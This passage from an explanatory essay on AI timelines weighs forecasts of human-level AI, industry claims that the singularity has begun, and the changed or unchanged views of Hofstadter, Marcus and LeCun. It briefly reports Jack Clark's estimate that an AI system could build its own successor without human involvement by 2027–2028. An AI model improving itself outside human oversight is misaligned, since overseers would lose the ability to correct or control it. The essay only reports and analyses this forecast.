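| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | 2050 | The same |

The Metaculus dates are from July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's dates come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) and assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80 per cent likely. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's condition is harder to meet than Metaculus's because it covers every such occupation, so a single lagging one would delay the date. But the institute has found that its median expert substantially underestimates progress on benchmarks, which suggests that 2050 may be too late even for that condition.

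The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, bases its forecast on METR's trend. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* puts the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete at 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, task length would grow from 16 hours in March 2026 to a full working year in the second half of 2028, after seven doublings. The group's main milestone is an automated coder that can replace a company's entire programming staff. Even if that milestone arrives on time, Kurzweil's forecast could remain unfulfilled, because programmers are a small part of the workforce.

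Kurzweil could win his bet with Kapor and still be wrong about human-level AI. He treats the Turing test as proof of general ability, but a program might imitate a person perfectly in conversation long before it could run a laboratory or repair a roof.

### Claims that the singularity has begun

Several leaders of the AI industry have announced that the singularity is already under way. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), a year before his remarks of July 2026, Sam Altman wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He borrows the image from Vinge but uses it for accelerating change. He can't mean a point beyond which the future is unknowable, as Vinge did, because he confidently predicts in the same essay that people in the 2030s will still love their families and swim in lakes.

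Elon Musk posted in January 2026 that "we have entered the Singularity", in reply to a software founder who had finished an unusual number of coding projects over the Christmas holidays. This is also a claim about speed, and a weak one, because it is based only on programmers getting more done. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has been more careful. He says the world is in the foothills of the singularity, which implies that most of the change is still to come.

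Jack Clark of Anthropic means something closer to an intelligence explosion, and his forecast, unlike Altman's and Musk's statements, can be proved wrong. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026), he gives about a 30 per cent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by 2027, and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028.

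Kurzweil defines the singularity as a merger of human and machine intelligence, which he dates to 2045, and by that definition it has not begun. Vinge's definition requires that people's forecasts stop working. The speed of AI progress has recently surprised forecasters, but they can still measure the trend. The claim that the singularity has begun is plausible only if the word means accelerating change, and in that sense people could have made the claim at almost any time since the Industrial Revolution.

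The industry's earlier predictions are a reason for caution. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September. The prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad was correct. The other four that had come due were wrong, including Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The sample is small, and it is unrepresentative because the predictions were chosen for their prominence, but all four wrong predictions were too early.

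### Changed minds and unchanged ones

In 2007 Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because nobody could separate the sense in them from the nonsense. He had expected machines to take centuries to rival the human mind. In a 2023 interview he said that recent AI systems had made his core beliefs collapse, and that he feared machines would soon leave people far behind. His change of mind shows how badly recent progress fitted his theory of thought, but it is not new evidence about when machines will surpass people.

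Gary Marcus has not changed his position. When Elon Musk said in 2022 that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, Marcus offered to bet against it. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) report that other experts raised the stake to $500,000 and that Kevin Kelly offered to host the wager alongside Kurzweil's, but Musk never replied. Marcus proposed five tests, including working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen and translating published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Programs have since made great progress with the proofs, but robots still struggle in kitchens. In September 2026, Marcus disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI.

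Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, still calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026). He thinks that machines must learn how the physical world works and that text alone cannot teach them this. Kurzweil's forecast does not depend on any particular method, so both men could be right, but only if developers find a different method and bring it to human level in about three years.
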